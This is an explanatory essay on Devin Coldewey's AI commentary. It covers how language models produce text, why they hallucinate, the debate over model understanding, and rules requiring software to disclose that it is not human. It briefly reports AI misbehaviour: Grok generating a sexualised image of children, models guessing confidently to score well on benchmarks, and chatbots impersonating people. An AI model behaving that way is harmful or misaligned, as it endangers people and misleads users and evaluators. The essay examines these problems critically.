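# Devin Coldewey's explanations of AI for general readers

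## Coldewey, his readers and the pieces

Devin Coldewey is a Seattle-based writer and photographer who covered technology, science and space for TechCrunch, an American news site about startups and the technology industry. His writing on artificial intelligence (AI) for general readers includes the explainer "WTF is AI?" and the essay "Against pseudanthropy", in which he proposes banning software from pseudanthropy, his word for impersonating people.

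Coldewey covers AI as a reporter with a wide beat. His own site also lists work for MSNBC.com, NBC News and the photography site DPReview, along with radio and television appearances. The latest stories there date from about May 2024, so the site shows his work up to then, not his current job. Most of these stories concern AI in some way: the hidden instructions that OpenAI gives its models, a new version of Google DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold, the problem of paying creators in an age of generative AI, and the Rabbit r1, a gadget that in his view "shipped half-baked". Another is about an Apple advertisement that he found disgusting.

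Michael Arrington and Keith Teare founded TechCrunch in 2005. It has had several owners, and the investment firm Regent bought it from Yahoo in March 2025. One web-analytics estimate put its audience at about 12 million monthly visitors in September 2024. At its yearly conference, Disrupt, young companies pitch to judges for a $100,000 prize before an audience of entrepreneurs, investors and technology enthusiasts. If TechCrunch's readers resemble that audience, many of them know what a funding round is, but fewer could explain how a language model works.

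That audience makes it slightly awkward to criticize the industry in TechCrunch, since some of the readers build or finance the products. This closeness has caused trouble before. Arrington left in 2011 after critics objected to his investments in companies the site covered. A bonus episode of TechCrunch's podcast followed Coldewey and a colleague, Harri Weber, as they walked through the conference exhibition hall and talked to startups.

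### The explainer and the essay

One of the two pieces is an explainer, which tells newcomers what a thing is, and the other, "Against pseudanthropy", is advocacy. In it, Coldewey argues for rules that would make software identify itself, and he describes today's AI systems as "sophisticated statistical models". The essay was out by 22 December 2023, when the blogger J. Mason linked to it in a short post with the same title. Mason quoted the central proposal and called the piece "great", but thought it got "a bit silly" where Coldewey suggests that AI systems should speak only in rhyming couplets.

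This account of Coldewey's ideas is based on his site, TechCrunch's podcast pages, and other people's quotations and commentary. It cannot describe the argument of "WTF is AI?" in detail. The explanation of language models further down comes from other sources and is not a summary of his.

### What Coldewey said on the air

Coldewey talked about AI at some length on a TechCrunch podcast in March 2023, the week OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The episode, *SVB, HSBC, GPT, TGIF and other TC news*, has a machine-made transcript. The host, Darrell Etherington, asked why so many companies had announced AI products in the same few days. Coldewey said that when one company releases something, the others scramble to put out whatever they have been working on, and that some of it is bad enough that they don't let anybody use it.

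Coldewey said of the new models that "no one knows what these things are good for," and the feats that impressed him most were the hardest to sell. He gave the example of a film script about a planet where everybody walks upside down. He was amazed that a program could write it but questioned why anyone would want it. He thought Microsoft's plan to have an assistant suggest formulas in Excel was the opposite case, because it would be useful to some people but excite almost no one.

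One application did win Coldewey over. Be My Eyes, an app through which blind people ask sighted volunteers to look through their phone's camera, was testing GPT-4, which accepts images as well as text, in the volunteer's place. He described a diner who asks what dishes are on a printed menu, then asks whether any of them contains a certain ingredient, and so avoids an allergic reaction. The follow-up question matters because a program that could only read the menu aloud couldn't answer it. OpenAI had said only that a single company was trying the image feature. Coldewey wondered which one, "and went and found out".

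Coldewey softened his first remark before the conversation ended because of OpenAI's partners. Be My Eyes and the language-teaching app Duolingo had been using GPT-4 for months before the public heard of it, and he took that as a sign that OpenAI was moving beyond releasing a model and waiting to see what people did with it. He said he was speculating about how the company had chosen these partners.

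Coldewey also said that a model that could take in and produce speech as well as text would be a major step towards "general purpose" AI, meaning one tool with many uses. He distinguished this from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for a system that can match people at most intellectual work. Headlines often blur the two. "General purpose" describes a product's range of uses, while AGI concerns how its abilities compare with a person's, so evidence for one is weaker evidence for the other than it may seem.

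Etherington suggested that AGI was still OpenAI's ultimate goal. "Their ultimate goal is to make a huge amount of money," Coldewey replied. He added that the goal may have shifted after the founding, and that money was a pretty nice side benefit if it wasn't the aim.

Two more episodes that spring dealt with the same suspicion of the industry. TechCrunch billed one as a talk with Coldewey about hype drowning out the "shadier possible cultural side effects" of AI. The other, *AI doomerism is overblown and other TC news* (2023), came out on 2 June, days after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and others in the industry signed a statement warning that AI might cause human extinction. In the programme notes, TechCrunch asks how much of the alarm is "self-serving theater". The notes give Coldewey's topic but not his reasons. The suspicion is reasonable, but it can't settle the question, because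 a company may profit from a warning that is also true.

Coldewey's language in March was looser than the essay's. He told Etherington that GPT-4 could "describe and understand images". By the end of the year he was calling such systems statistical models and objecting when they behave as if they were "living, thinking peers to humans".

Many people switch between the two ways of talking, and there is still disagreement over whether "understand" is ever the right word for what a model does. Following that dispute takes some knowledge of how the programs work.

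### How a language model produces text

The computer scientist John McCarthy coined the phrase "artificial intelligence" in 1955. According to Quanta Magazine's April 2025 glossary, *What the Most Essential Terms in AI Really Mean*, it now refers mainly to systems built on neural networks. A neural network is a large set of simple mathematical functions arranged in layers. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers set during training. There may be billions or even trillions of them.

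A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It is then usually trained further to answer questions and act as an assistant. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. Repeating these steps can produce a whole essay.

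In this example, the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The probabilities below are invented, and each city counts as one token for simplicity.

| Next token | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.62 |
| Sydney | 0.25 |
| Melbourne | 0.03 |
| All other tokens together | 0.10 |

If the software always takes the likeliest token, it prints "Canberra" every time. Often it instead picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which makes the writing more varied, but then about 28 runs in 100 name the wrong city. If it picks "Sydney", the next calculation starts from "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and the model predicts what tends to follow those words. If a comma has a probability of 0.30 at that point, the chance of getting "Sydney" and then a comma is 0.25 × 0.30, or 0.075. After the comma might come a confident detail about Sydney's parliament buildings.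 The model may also correct itself, but the wrong word stays in the text it is continuing.

The model's probabilities come from training. The training program shows the model a stretch of real text, hides what follows, and checks how much probability the model gave to the token that came next. A standard penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the real text continued with "Canberra", a model that gave it 0.62 would incur a penalty of about 0.48. The program then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. If the probability rose to 0.70, the penalty would fall to about 0.36, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero. After many such adjustments over an enormous body of text, the model has picked up a good deal of grammar, fact and style, as well as errors that many people repeat in writing, because all of these help with prediction.

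This first stage is called pretraining. For ChatGPT, OpenAI used hundreds of billions of words from the internet, according to Quanta Magazine. A model that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant. When given a question, it may well continue with four more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

So developers train the model again. For ChatGPT, OpenAI used reinforcement learning with human feedback. People judge the model's answers, their judgments become a numerical reward, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make answers like the better-rated ones more likely. The model still produces one token at a time, but text that reads like a helpful reply is now more probable. A chatbot's polite, conversational manner comes largely from this stage. The method's weakness is that when raters miss a fluent mistake, they reward it as much as a correct answer.

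Developers can also steer a finished model without retraining it. In the GPT-4 episode, Coldewey described one way to do this, a "system message" placed before the conversation. It can tell the model that it is Socrates or a pirate, or that it must never do a particular thing. The message leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but it shifts the probabilities of everything after it because it is more text for the model to continue from.

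Because the parameters normally stay fixed while a model answers, its built-in knowledge stops at a cutoff date. Quanta Magazine gives the example of Anthropic's 2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose cutoff was October 2024. A model can still use newer facts if a person or a search tool puts them into its text. Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, then predict the answer from text that includes those steps. This often helps with complicated requests.

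A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. Quanta Magazine uses the word more broadly, to include a picture of a hand with seven fingers, and calls the term common but controversial. The term is a little misleading, because a person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there. The model in the example printed "Sydney" by the same procedure that would have printed "Canberra", and that procedure doesn't check whether the sentence is true.

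Always choosing the most likely token would fix the Australian example but not the larger problem. For an obscure question, the most likely continuation may itself be false, and the software would then repeat the same falsehood on every run. Further training can make such errors less frequent, for instance by rewarding "I don't know" over a wrong answer, and a search tool can supply the missing fact. Quanta Magazine credited reinforcement learning with helping models avoid hallucinations, but as of April 2025 it reported no foolproof way to prevent them.

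## Are language models only statistical models?

*Against pseudanthropy* calls AI systems "sophisticated statistical models", which accurately describes how developers build language models. People who talk this way often mean something stronger, such as that the models understand nothing or that their abilities will therefore always be narrow. The phrase alone doesn't commit Coldewey to either view, and neither follows from the fact that the models learn by predicting text.

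A training goal determines which outputs lower a network's penalty, but not how the network produces them. A network trained to predict the next word of a chemistry textbook could store phrases that tend to occur together, or it could come to compute something that corresponds to the chemistry. Either would improve its predictions. Researchers have to examine the network to find out which happened, and the answer may differ from one subject to another. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that, from a statistical standpoint, the autocomplete view of a language model matters no more than the fact that people speak one word at a time. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the comparison, but the point about statistics doesn't depend on who makes it.

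Prediction is also only the first stage of training, and people's ratings shape what follows, so The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* concludes that ChatGPT and similar programs are "not simply language models". Training on ratings makes "statistical model" a less informative label, but it isn't evidence of understanding, since a network might learn to produce answers that raters prefer without understanding them.

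### The case against understanding

The linguist Emily Bender (2026), who coined the label "stochastic parrot" with colleagues in 2021, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that language models manipulate only the form of language, meaning which words occur with which. Readers understand a text by asking what its author must have been trying to convey, not by extracting a meaning contained in the words. They therefore have to imagine a mind behind the text, and they do this even when a machine wrote it. Fluent writing is thus poor evidence that a program understands anything.

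Bender borrows an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, a sentence about police who denied protestors a permit because "they" feared violence. Here "they" refers to the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it refers to the protestors. A program that translates the sentence into French may have to know which group is meant to pick the right pronoun. Bender grants that patterns in text can approximate the answer, but argues that the general case requires knowing what the words mean and how protests work.

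Bender is also skeptical of test scores. A benchmark is a finite set of questions, and anyone who concludes from a benchmark score that a model can "reason" is extrapolating to everything outside that set. Bender considers the extrapolation unsupported without a theory of how the system gets its answers. There are good precedents for this worry. The Yale Review describes a 2018 paper on a network that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy, but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because doctors' pictures of malignant lesions often did.

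All this shows that fluency and good marks can't prove understanding. To show that understanding is absent, Bender also needs her claim that models process only form, which other researchers dispute. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that a network that learns to predict text accurately is "learning a world model", an internal representation of whatever the text is about. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained only on language "will never approximate human intelligence". Nobody can settle this by talking to a chatbot, so some researchers have turned to much smaller networks whose "world" they know completely.

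### A board game and a solar system

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs. For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) wrote out 20 million games of random but legal moves as sequences of tokens, one for each square played. They then trained an eight-layer GPT-type model to predict the next token. They didn't give it the rules or any information about a board, so at the start of training, the tokens for two neighbouring squares were just two of 60 arbitrary symbols.

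On games outside its training set, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It can't have done this by memorizing games. When the researchers trained it on 20 million games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and therefore a quarter of all possible games, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network kept track of the board by training a second, smaller network, called a probe, to work out from the first one's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got 26.2% wrong on a network with random parameters, so most of the information came from training. Because a probe can also pick up information that the network never uses, the researchers then altered the network's activity partway through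 a calculation, until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and checked whether the predicted moves were now the legal ones for the altered board. They concluded that the network's predictions depended on its representation of the board.

Later work has strengthened this result. In 2022, linear probes, the simplest kind, had failed, with error rates that never fell below 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains that they failed because they looked for black and white discs, while the network encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the perspective of the player whose turn it is. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*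 (2025) treats Othello as a compelling example of a model updating an internal picture of a changing situation.

A similar experiment with planets had the opposite result. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found geometric rules that predicted where a planet would be, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of force that also solved many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a model could also get from predicting orbits to finding the law behind them. They simulated planets orbiting under Newton's laws, recorded their positions at regular intervals, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, to predict the next positions. Its predictions were good, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

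Then the researchers trained the model a little more, on a small set of examples that gave the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its path. A model that had learned something like Newton's law should have needed only a few examples to work out the other forces, but this one got them wrong. When the researchers searched for a formula that would fit its answers, they found a different nonsensical one for each sample of data. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), the failure persisted even in a model the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with as many as 20 billion tokens of training data, and its cause was still unclear.

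Vafa and colleagues also tested models on Othello. They trained each model briefly on many small invented tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board. They checked whether the model gave the same answer for two games that had reached the same board, and different answers for different boards. Both checks are necessary because a model that always gives the same answer would pass the first. The models tended to group games by which moves were legal next. Two different boards can allow the same moves, so this shortcut works for predicting moves but fails on other tasks.

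The two Othello results are compatible. Li and colleagues found that a network used a representation of the board for the task it was trained on, while Vafa and colleagues found that networks didn't rely on the board when they had to learn something new. So learning to predict can produce an internal model of the thing behind the data, but accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a model that carries over to other uses. These were small networks trained on a single subject, so it would be rash to infer from them what a commercial chatbot contains.

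Part of the dispute is about what "understanding" means, which no experiment can settle. If it means keeping track of a situation and using that to choose an output, the Othello network has a little of it. Bender's standard involves working out what someone meant to communicate, and a list of Othello moves doesn't communicate anything, so Bender could accept all of these numbers without changing the argument.

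### Why models hallucinate

Hallucination might seem to support the sceptics, because a program that understood a question ought to notice when it had no answer. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation begins with pretraining. They argue that producing a valid statement is harder than recognizing one, because a model that produces text is implicitly judging every candidate statement. Suppose someone used the model to judge a set of statements, half of them true and half plausible but false. Under certain conditions, the model's error rate when producing text is at least about twice its error rate when judging. If it misjudged 10% of the statements, at least about 20% of its own output would be false.

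How often a model misjudges depends on the subject. A model can learn spelling well because it follows patterns, but birthdays don't follow any. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. When many facts turn up only once in a sample, many others probably didn't turn up at all. This holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but then it would predict text very badly.

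The result applies to any model fitted to the distribution of language, whether or not it produces one word at a time. Hallucination is therefore weaker evidence for the "mere autocomplete" view than it seems.

Later training teaches models to admit ignorance to some extent, but Kalai and colleagues think that scoring hinders this. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one or a blank. A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, more than a blank would. If a wrong answer loses half a point, the same guess earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or −0.2, and it is better to abstain.

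Over a whole test, this can change which model looks best. For example, two models might each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 30 correctly, but one abstains when it is unsure and the other always guesses.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Blank | Score with no penalty | Score with half a point off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
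| Always guesses | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76 | 64 |

Without a penalty for false answers, the model that produced 24 of them ranks first, so a developer who wants to lead the rankings has a reason to build that model. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

They propose stating a confidence threshold in the instructions of the main benchmarks. If the threshold is *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so guessing is worthwhile only if the model's chance of being right is above *t*. A threshold of one third means a penalty of half a point, and a threshold of 90% means a penalty of 9 points. The arithmetic shows that the incentive exists, but not how much changing the benchmarks would reduce hallucination.

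Human raters add to the problem because they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters like answers that agree with them. It also describes a 2024 proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. The proof counts any mismatch between the model's output and the correct one as hallucination, which, read literally, would include "I don't know". A model can still avoid stating falsehoods by abstaining, though it will be less useful.

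Larger models can estimate fairly well how likely they are to be right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, according to *The System Hallucination Scale*, so they already have at least some of the information they would need to hold back from guessing. Search tools also help, but when a search finds nothing, the usual scoring still favours a guess.

### What the models could do in 2026

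Language models' progress in mathematics counts against the idea that prediction confines them to narrow abilities. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked leading models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed and is perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

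The proof is 17 million lines long. Alpöge released it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof as correct and explains the checks. Volunteers confirmed that the files compile, that the theorem proved is exactly the Riemann hypothesis, and that several independently written checking programs accept the proof. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland reports that all 175,187 parts of the proof passed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

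Bender's complaint about benchmarks has little force here, because an open problem has no answer key that could have been in the training data, and nobody has to extrapolate from a sample of questions to know that the proof is right. Lean also provides a procedure for rejecting false statements, which a language model lacks when it names the capital of Australia. A model that hallucinates in half its attempts at a proof can still do excellent mathematics if a reliable checker rejects the bad ones.

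The Riemann hypothesis was one of many successes. In early October OpenAI had released results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counted 63% of these as fully solved, and that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Only 21% were counterexamples, so most of the results took more than finding a single case that breaks a rule. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was around 9%. Within days it had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for research at this level.

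Some of the ideas in these proofs came from people. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognized one of his favourite tricks, replacing one geometric object with another, in the solutions to two unrelated problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and noted that mathematicians themselves are said to rely on a few tricks used repeatedly, though a sceptic could call the solutions' use of his trick recombination of the training text.

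A proof can also be found before it is understood. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three more discoveries on 26 October, and the company described its manuscripts as "raw research data". It had asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of them.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, grouped into families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. They succeeded on every family when one success in several tries was enough, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants.

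Some of that drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The test is also harder than ordinary use, because the researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had already failed. So 86% isn't an estimate of how reliable these models are in general, but the result does show that they often fail at things they can do, which a single score wouldn't show.

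This helps explain how the same kind of program can settle a famous conjecture and also miscount mugs. In research mathematics, one success is enough, and a checker can discard the failures. Most everyday uses have no checker, and the user sees only one answer.

### Hype and dismissal

"Autocomplete on steroids" was a common dismissal of early chatbots, but it is now outdated. Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they credit AI with "PhD-level intelligence". In people, one skill is a fairly good guide to similar ones, so someone with a doctorate in mathematics can almost certainly count mugs. The Yale Review points out that this doesn't hold for AI. Even Sutskever, who believes that models learn about the world, said in 2025 that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". It is therefore a mistake to judge all of a model's abilities by one silly error or one brilliant proof.

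Bender observes that the term "artificial intelligence" covers chatbots, protein-structure programs and much else, so sellers can use the success of one system to lend credibility to another. Buyers would do better to ask for evidence that a system can do the task they have in mind. The blind diner with an allergy whom Coldewey described in 2023, for example, needs a program that reads the menu correctly every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

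## Should software be allowed to pass as human?

*Against pseudanthropy* is about people mistaking a language model for a person, which can happen whether or not the model understands anything. In the passage that Mason quoted, Coldewey says software must not behave as if it were a living, thinking peer and must give "positive, unmistakable signals" of what it is. Anyone should be able to recognise AI output immediately, without an expert or a forensic audit. Otherwise, he warns, billions of people will deal with machines without their knowledge or consent.

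The rhyming couplets that Mason found silly were meant to sound like Snow White's magic mirror. Even so, Mason tagged the post "butlerian-jihad", after the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, which suggests some sympathy with the cause. At about the same time, Crooked Timber's *Ban LLMs Using First-Person Pronouns*, a blog post from May 2023, proposed independently of Coldewey that language models should stop calling themselves "I" and perhaps use a deliberately stilted grammar.

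Coldewey argues, roughly, that software should have to identify itself because people might understand something differently, or act on it differently, if they knew a machine was behind it, and many won't know unless something tells them. Evidence can show whether people would act differently and whether they can tell for themselves. Whether they have a right to know is a moral question, and the answer isn't automatically yes, because nobody has to disclose every fact that would change how people act; a shop assistant, for example, doesn't usually have to mention earning a commission.

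*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives some reasons for holding machines to stricter rules than people. Penalties for lying often depend on an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish for a program. Nobody can hold a program personally liable as they could an employee, and one system could tell personalised lies to millions of people. Strict rules for machines would also sacrifice less, since a machine's freedom to lie matters less than a person's.

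Evans and colleagues would judge a machine's statement by whether it is true, so that nobody has to work out what the machine believes. A chatbot's claim to be human is false whatever is going on inside the program. Evans and colleagues worry that whoever judges the truth could end up serving censors or propagandists. That danger is much smaller for a rule about identity, because a company knows when it is running a chatbot.

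### Would people act differently if they knew?

Some people plainly object when software writes someone's personal messages. hidde.blog, a blog about web technology, links to several cases. Neven Mrgan got an email from a friend who took a few paragraphs to ask a question, then mentioned using AI to write them. Mrgan compared it to a birthday card containing only the printed message. A dating-app user complained, "I'd already been ChatGPT-ed into bed at least once." The messages may have been well worded, but both recipients cared who had written them.

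Knowing that they are talking to software can also make people more open. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, cite research in which users liked chatbots because a program won't judge them or take offence. Coldewey's argument depends only on this knowledge making a difference, in either direction.

But a notice may not be enough. Ibrahim and Cheng say that anthropomorphism, attributing human traits to something that isn't human, is automatic and unconscious, and that even experts do it. It affects how much people trust and rely on a system, what they tell it about themselves, and how attached they become. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT built ELIZA, a simple scripted chatbot, and was disturbed by how quickly people formed a relationship with it. *Chatbots Are Not People*, a report by the American consumer group Public Citizen,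 quotes his conclusion that brief exposure could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

Ibrahim and Cheng also looked for anthropomorphism in researchers' own writing, using 41,836 abstracts of computational linguistics papers from 2007 to 2022. Wherever a sentence mentioned a system, network or model, they hid the term and used RoBERTa, an older language model, to estimate how likely different pronouns were to fill the gap. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "he" or "she" to the probability of "it". If those probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, the ratio is 3 and the score is about 1.1. Any score above zero counts as human-like.

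The share of abstracts with at least one such sentence rose from 5% to 11%. This measures a writing habit and doesn't show what the researchers believed.

There is more direct evidence that human-like design still influences people who know they are dealing with a machine. In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani cite research in which people behaved more positively towards more human-like systems, even when these were explicit about being machines. They also cite Marchegiani's argument that users can apply the wrong social norms to a chatbot even when they know it is one.

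A disclosure can even add to the confusion. In Heidelberg University's *In Conversation*, an interviewee, Kückelhaus, quotes a favourite line from Google's Gemini: "I am aware that I'm not a human being." It's true that Gemini isn't human, but "I am aware" suggests that it has a self.

In another case, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, generated a sexualised image of two young girls in December 2025, and a post signed "Grok" later apologised for it. At least one reader apparently took the post for a company statement, but Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* explains that Grok wrote it because a user asked for a "heartfelt apology". The signature showed that an AI system had produced the text, but not that the text was worthless as a record of what xAI thought or planned to do.

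The premise that people would act differently if they knew is sound, but it doesn't show that a notice would solve the problem. Human-like cues seem to keep working even after software identifies itself, so Coldewey's demand that software stop acting like a peer addresses more of the problem than his demand for a signal. It is hard to say how much more, because Babel and colleagues offer a framework rather than an experiment and didn't measure how much a notice changes what people do.

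### Can people tell for themselves?

The writer James Gleick, quoted on hidde.blog, considers the Turing test finished, saying "We've proven that we can be fooled." But machines have become very good at recognising machine writing.

In May 2026 critics accused a writer of using AI for a short story published in the magazine *Granta*. *Granta* asked Claude whether AI had written the story, and people mocked the magazine for it. The writer was cleared of misconduct and went on to win the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) argue that *Granta* was a few months early rather than naive.

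The researchers gave leading models one document at a time, with no web access or writing samples, and asked who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. On about 36,000 documents from 24 existing collections, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the texts that were entirely AI-generated. It wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 English texts that the researchers trusted to be human. Pangram, a commercial detector, did about equally well. One of the researchers works for the company that makes Pangram, but the result hardly favors its product, since one of the general-purpose models did the job for less than a tenth of the price.

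Accuracy depends on how the person and the machine shared the work. The table shows the percentage of documents in a smaller sample of 860 for which two models correctly identified who wrote the prose. The two are Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which anyone can download.

| Prose | Ideas | Claude Fable 5.2 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 100.0% | 85.6% |
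| Human | AI | 100.0% | 56.0% |
| AI | AI | 96.5% | 89.5% |
| AI | Human | 81.2% | 53.4% |

The case for a warning is weakest when a person supplies the ideas and a model writes the prose. Part of the problem is the definition, because Desai and colleagues count a text as AI prose if a model has polished it at all. In one collection, the lightest edits changed a median of only 2% of the words, and it isn't clear that readers would want a warning about those.

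The error rate for human writers matters even more. Suppose an editor receives 10,000 stories, 100 of them written entirely by AI. A detector that catches 97% of the AI stories and wrongly flags 0.01% of the human ones will flag 97 AI stories and about one human story. Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human. If all of those were mistakes, and the same rate applied to the editor's stories, about 50 human stories would be flagged along with the 97 AI ones. However, nobody could check who wrote the flagged articles, so some may have been written by AI.

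All this weakens the premise that people can't know unless software tells them. Detection has improved quickly. GPT-4o, from 2024, classified both the prose and the ideas correctly for 27% of the documents in the smaller sample, compared with 91% for the best current models. But the reader has to be suspicious enough to run a check, and Coldewey wants people to be able to recognize software without a forensic audit. The documents also averaged 751 words, far more than a typical message on a dating app, and the study doesn't cover voices on the phone.

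Relying on detection can also expose anonymous writers. From a single text, Fable 5.2 could identify the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 conference. If people routinely pasted what they read into a model to check whether a person wrote it, they could often find out which person, too. With a visible label, readers can tell whether software wrote something without exposing anybody. Detectors may be most useful for catching companies that leave the label off.

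### What European law now requires

The European Union has turned part of this idea into law. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Deepfakes, meaning generated or edited images, audio or video, need a label, and AI-generated content must carry a mark that software can read. For systems already on the market before August, the marking requirement starts on 2 December (European Commission, 2026).

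These duties come from Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. They apply to any company that puts AI systems on the EU market, wherever it is based, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice, which includes icons for labels, describes one way to comply.

The rules for text are narrower, requiring a visible label only if the text concerns a matter of public interest and no person has reviewed it or taken editorial control. CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* adds that routine corrections of spelling and grammar are exempt. The exemption for human review is riskier, because a publisher might call a quick glance a review.

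The EU rules and Coldewey's proposal differ most in how they treat a chatbot that has disclosed that it is software, and in how they treat cases where a person does the pretending.

| Situation | EU disclosure rules | Coldewey's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot passes itself off as a person | Forbidden: it must tell users that it is AI | Forbidden |
| A chatbot says that it is AI, then talks like a friend | Permitted | Forbidden if it behaves like a "peer" |
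| A person sends AI text as their own | Hidden mark in the text; visible label only for some public-interest text | Anyone should be able to recognise the text at once |

The EU rules wouldn't have required Mrgan's friend to label the email, since an email between friends isn't published text on a matter of public interest. A hidden mark wouldn't have helped Mrgan much either without a tool to read it. Coldewey's wording covers "anything originating in AI", but a rule for software can't control what someone does with the output afterwards. His rule could have worked for that email only if the signal were in the words themselves and the friend didn't change them.

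Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, expects the new rules to improve accountability but not to address the wider threats to European democracies, such as foreign interference, on their own. That seems right, since addressing those threats is a lot to expect of a label.

### What a ban would cost

The obvious objection to a disclosure rule is that people will evade it. A fraudster posing as a human caller won't label the call, and anyone can run a downloadable model without telling people what it is. Laws against fraud have the same weakness and are still worth having. A disclosure rule at least binds the large companies whose chatbots most people use. But the more consistently honest companies label their software, the more convincing unlabelled fakes become.

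Doing nothing also carries a risk. Schneier on Security's *Chatbots and Human Conversation* (2024) raises the possibility that people will never be sure whether they are chatting with a machine, and will treat one another "as inhuman regardless". The *Granta* story's writer has experienced some of this.

The same essay also allows that language models may turn out to be little more than tomorrow's word processor. Nobody labels a letter as written on a word processor, and if AI help becomes as ordinary, readers will learn nothing from a label on every text. Labels could also burden people who need the help. The hidde.blog writer, a sceptic about most uses of AI, mentions friends with disabilities who use it in meaningful ways. Coldewey calls recognisable AI output "an unmixed good", which is too strong for cases like these. The word processor comparison works less well for a chatbot that holds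 a conversation by itself, because the user may wrongly believe they are talking to a person.

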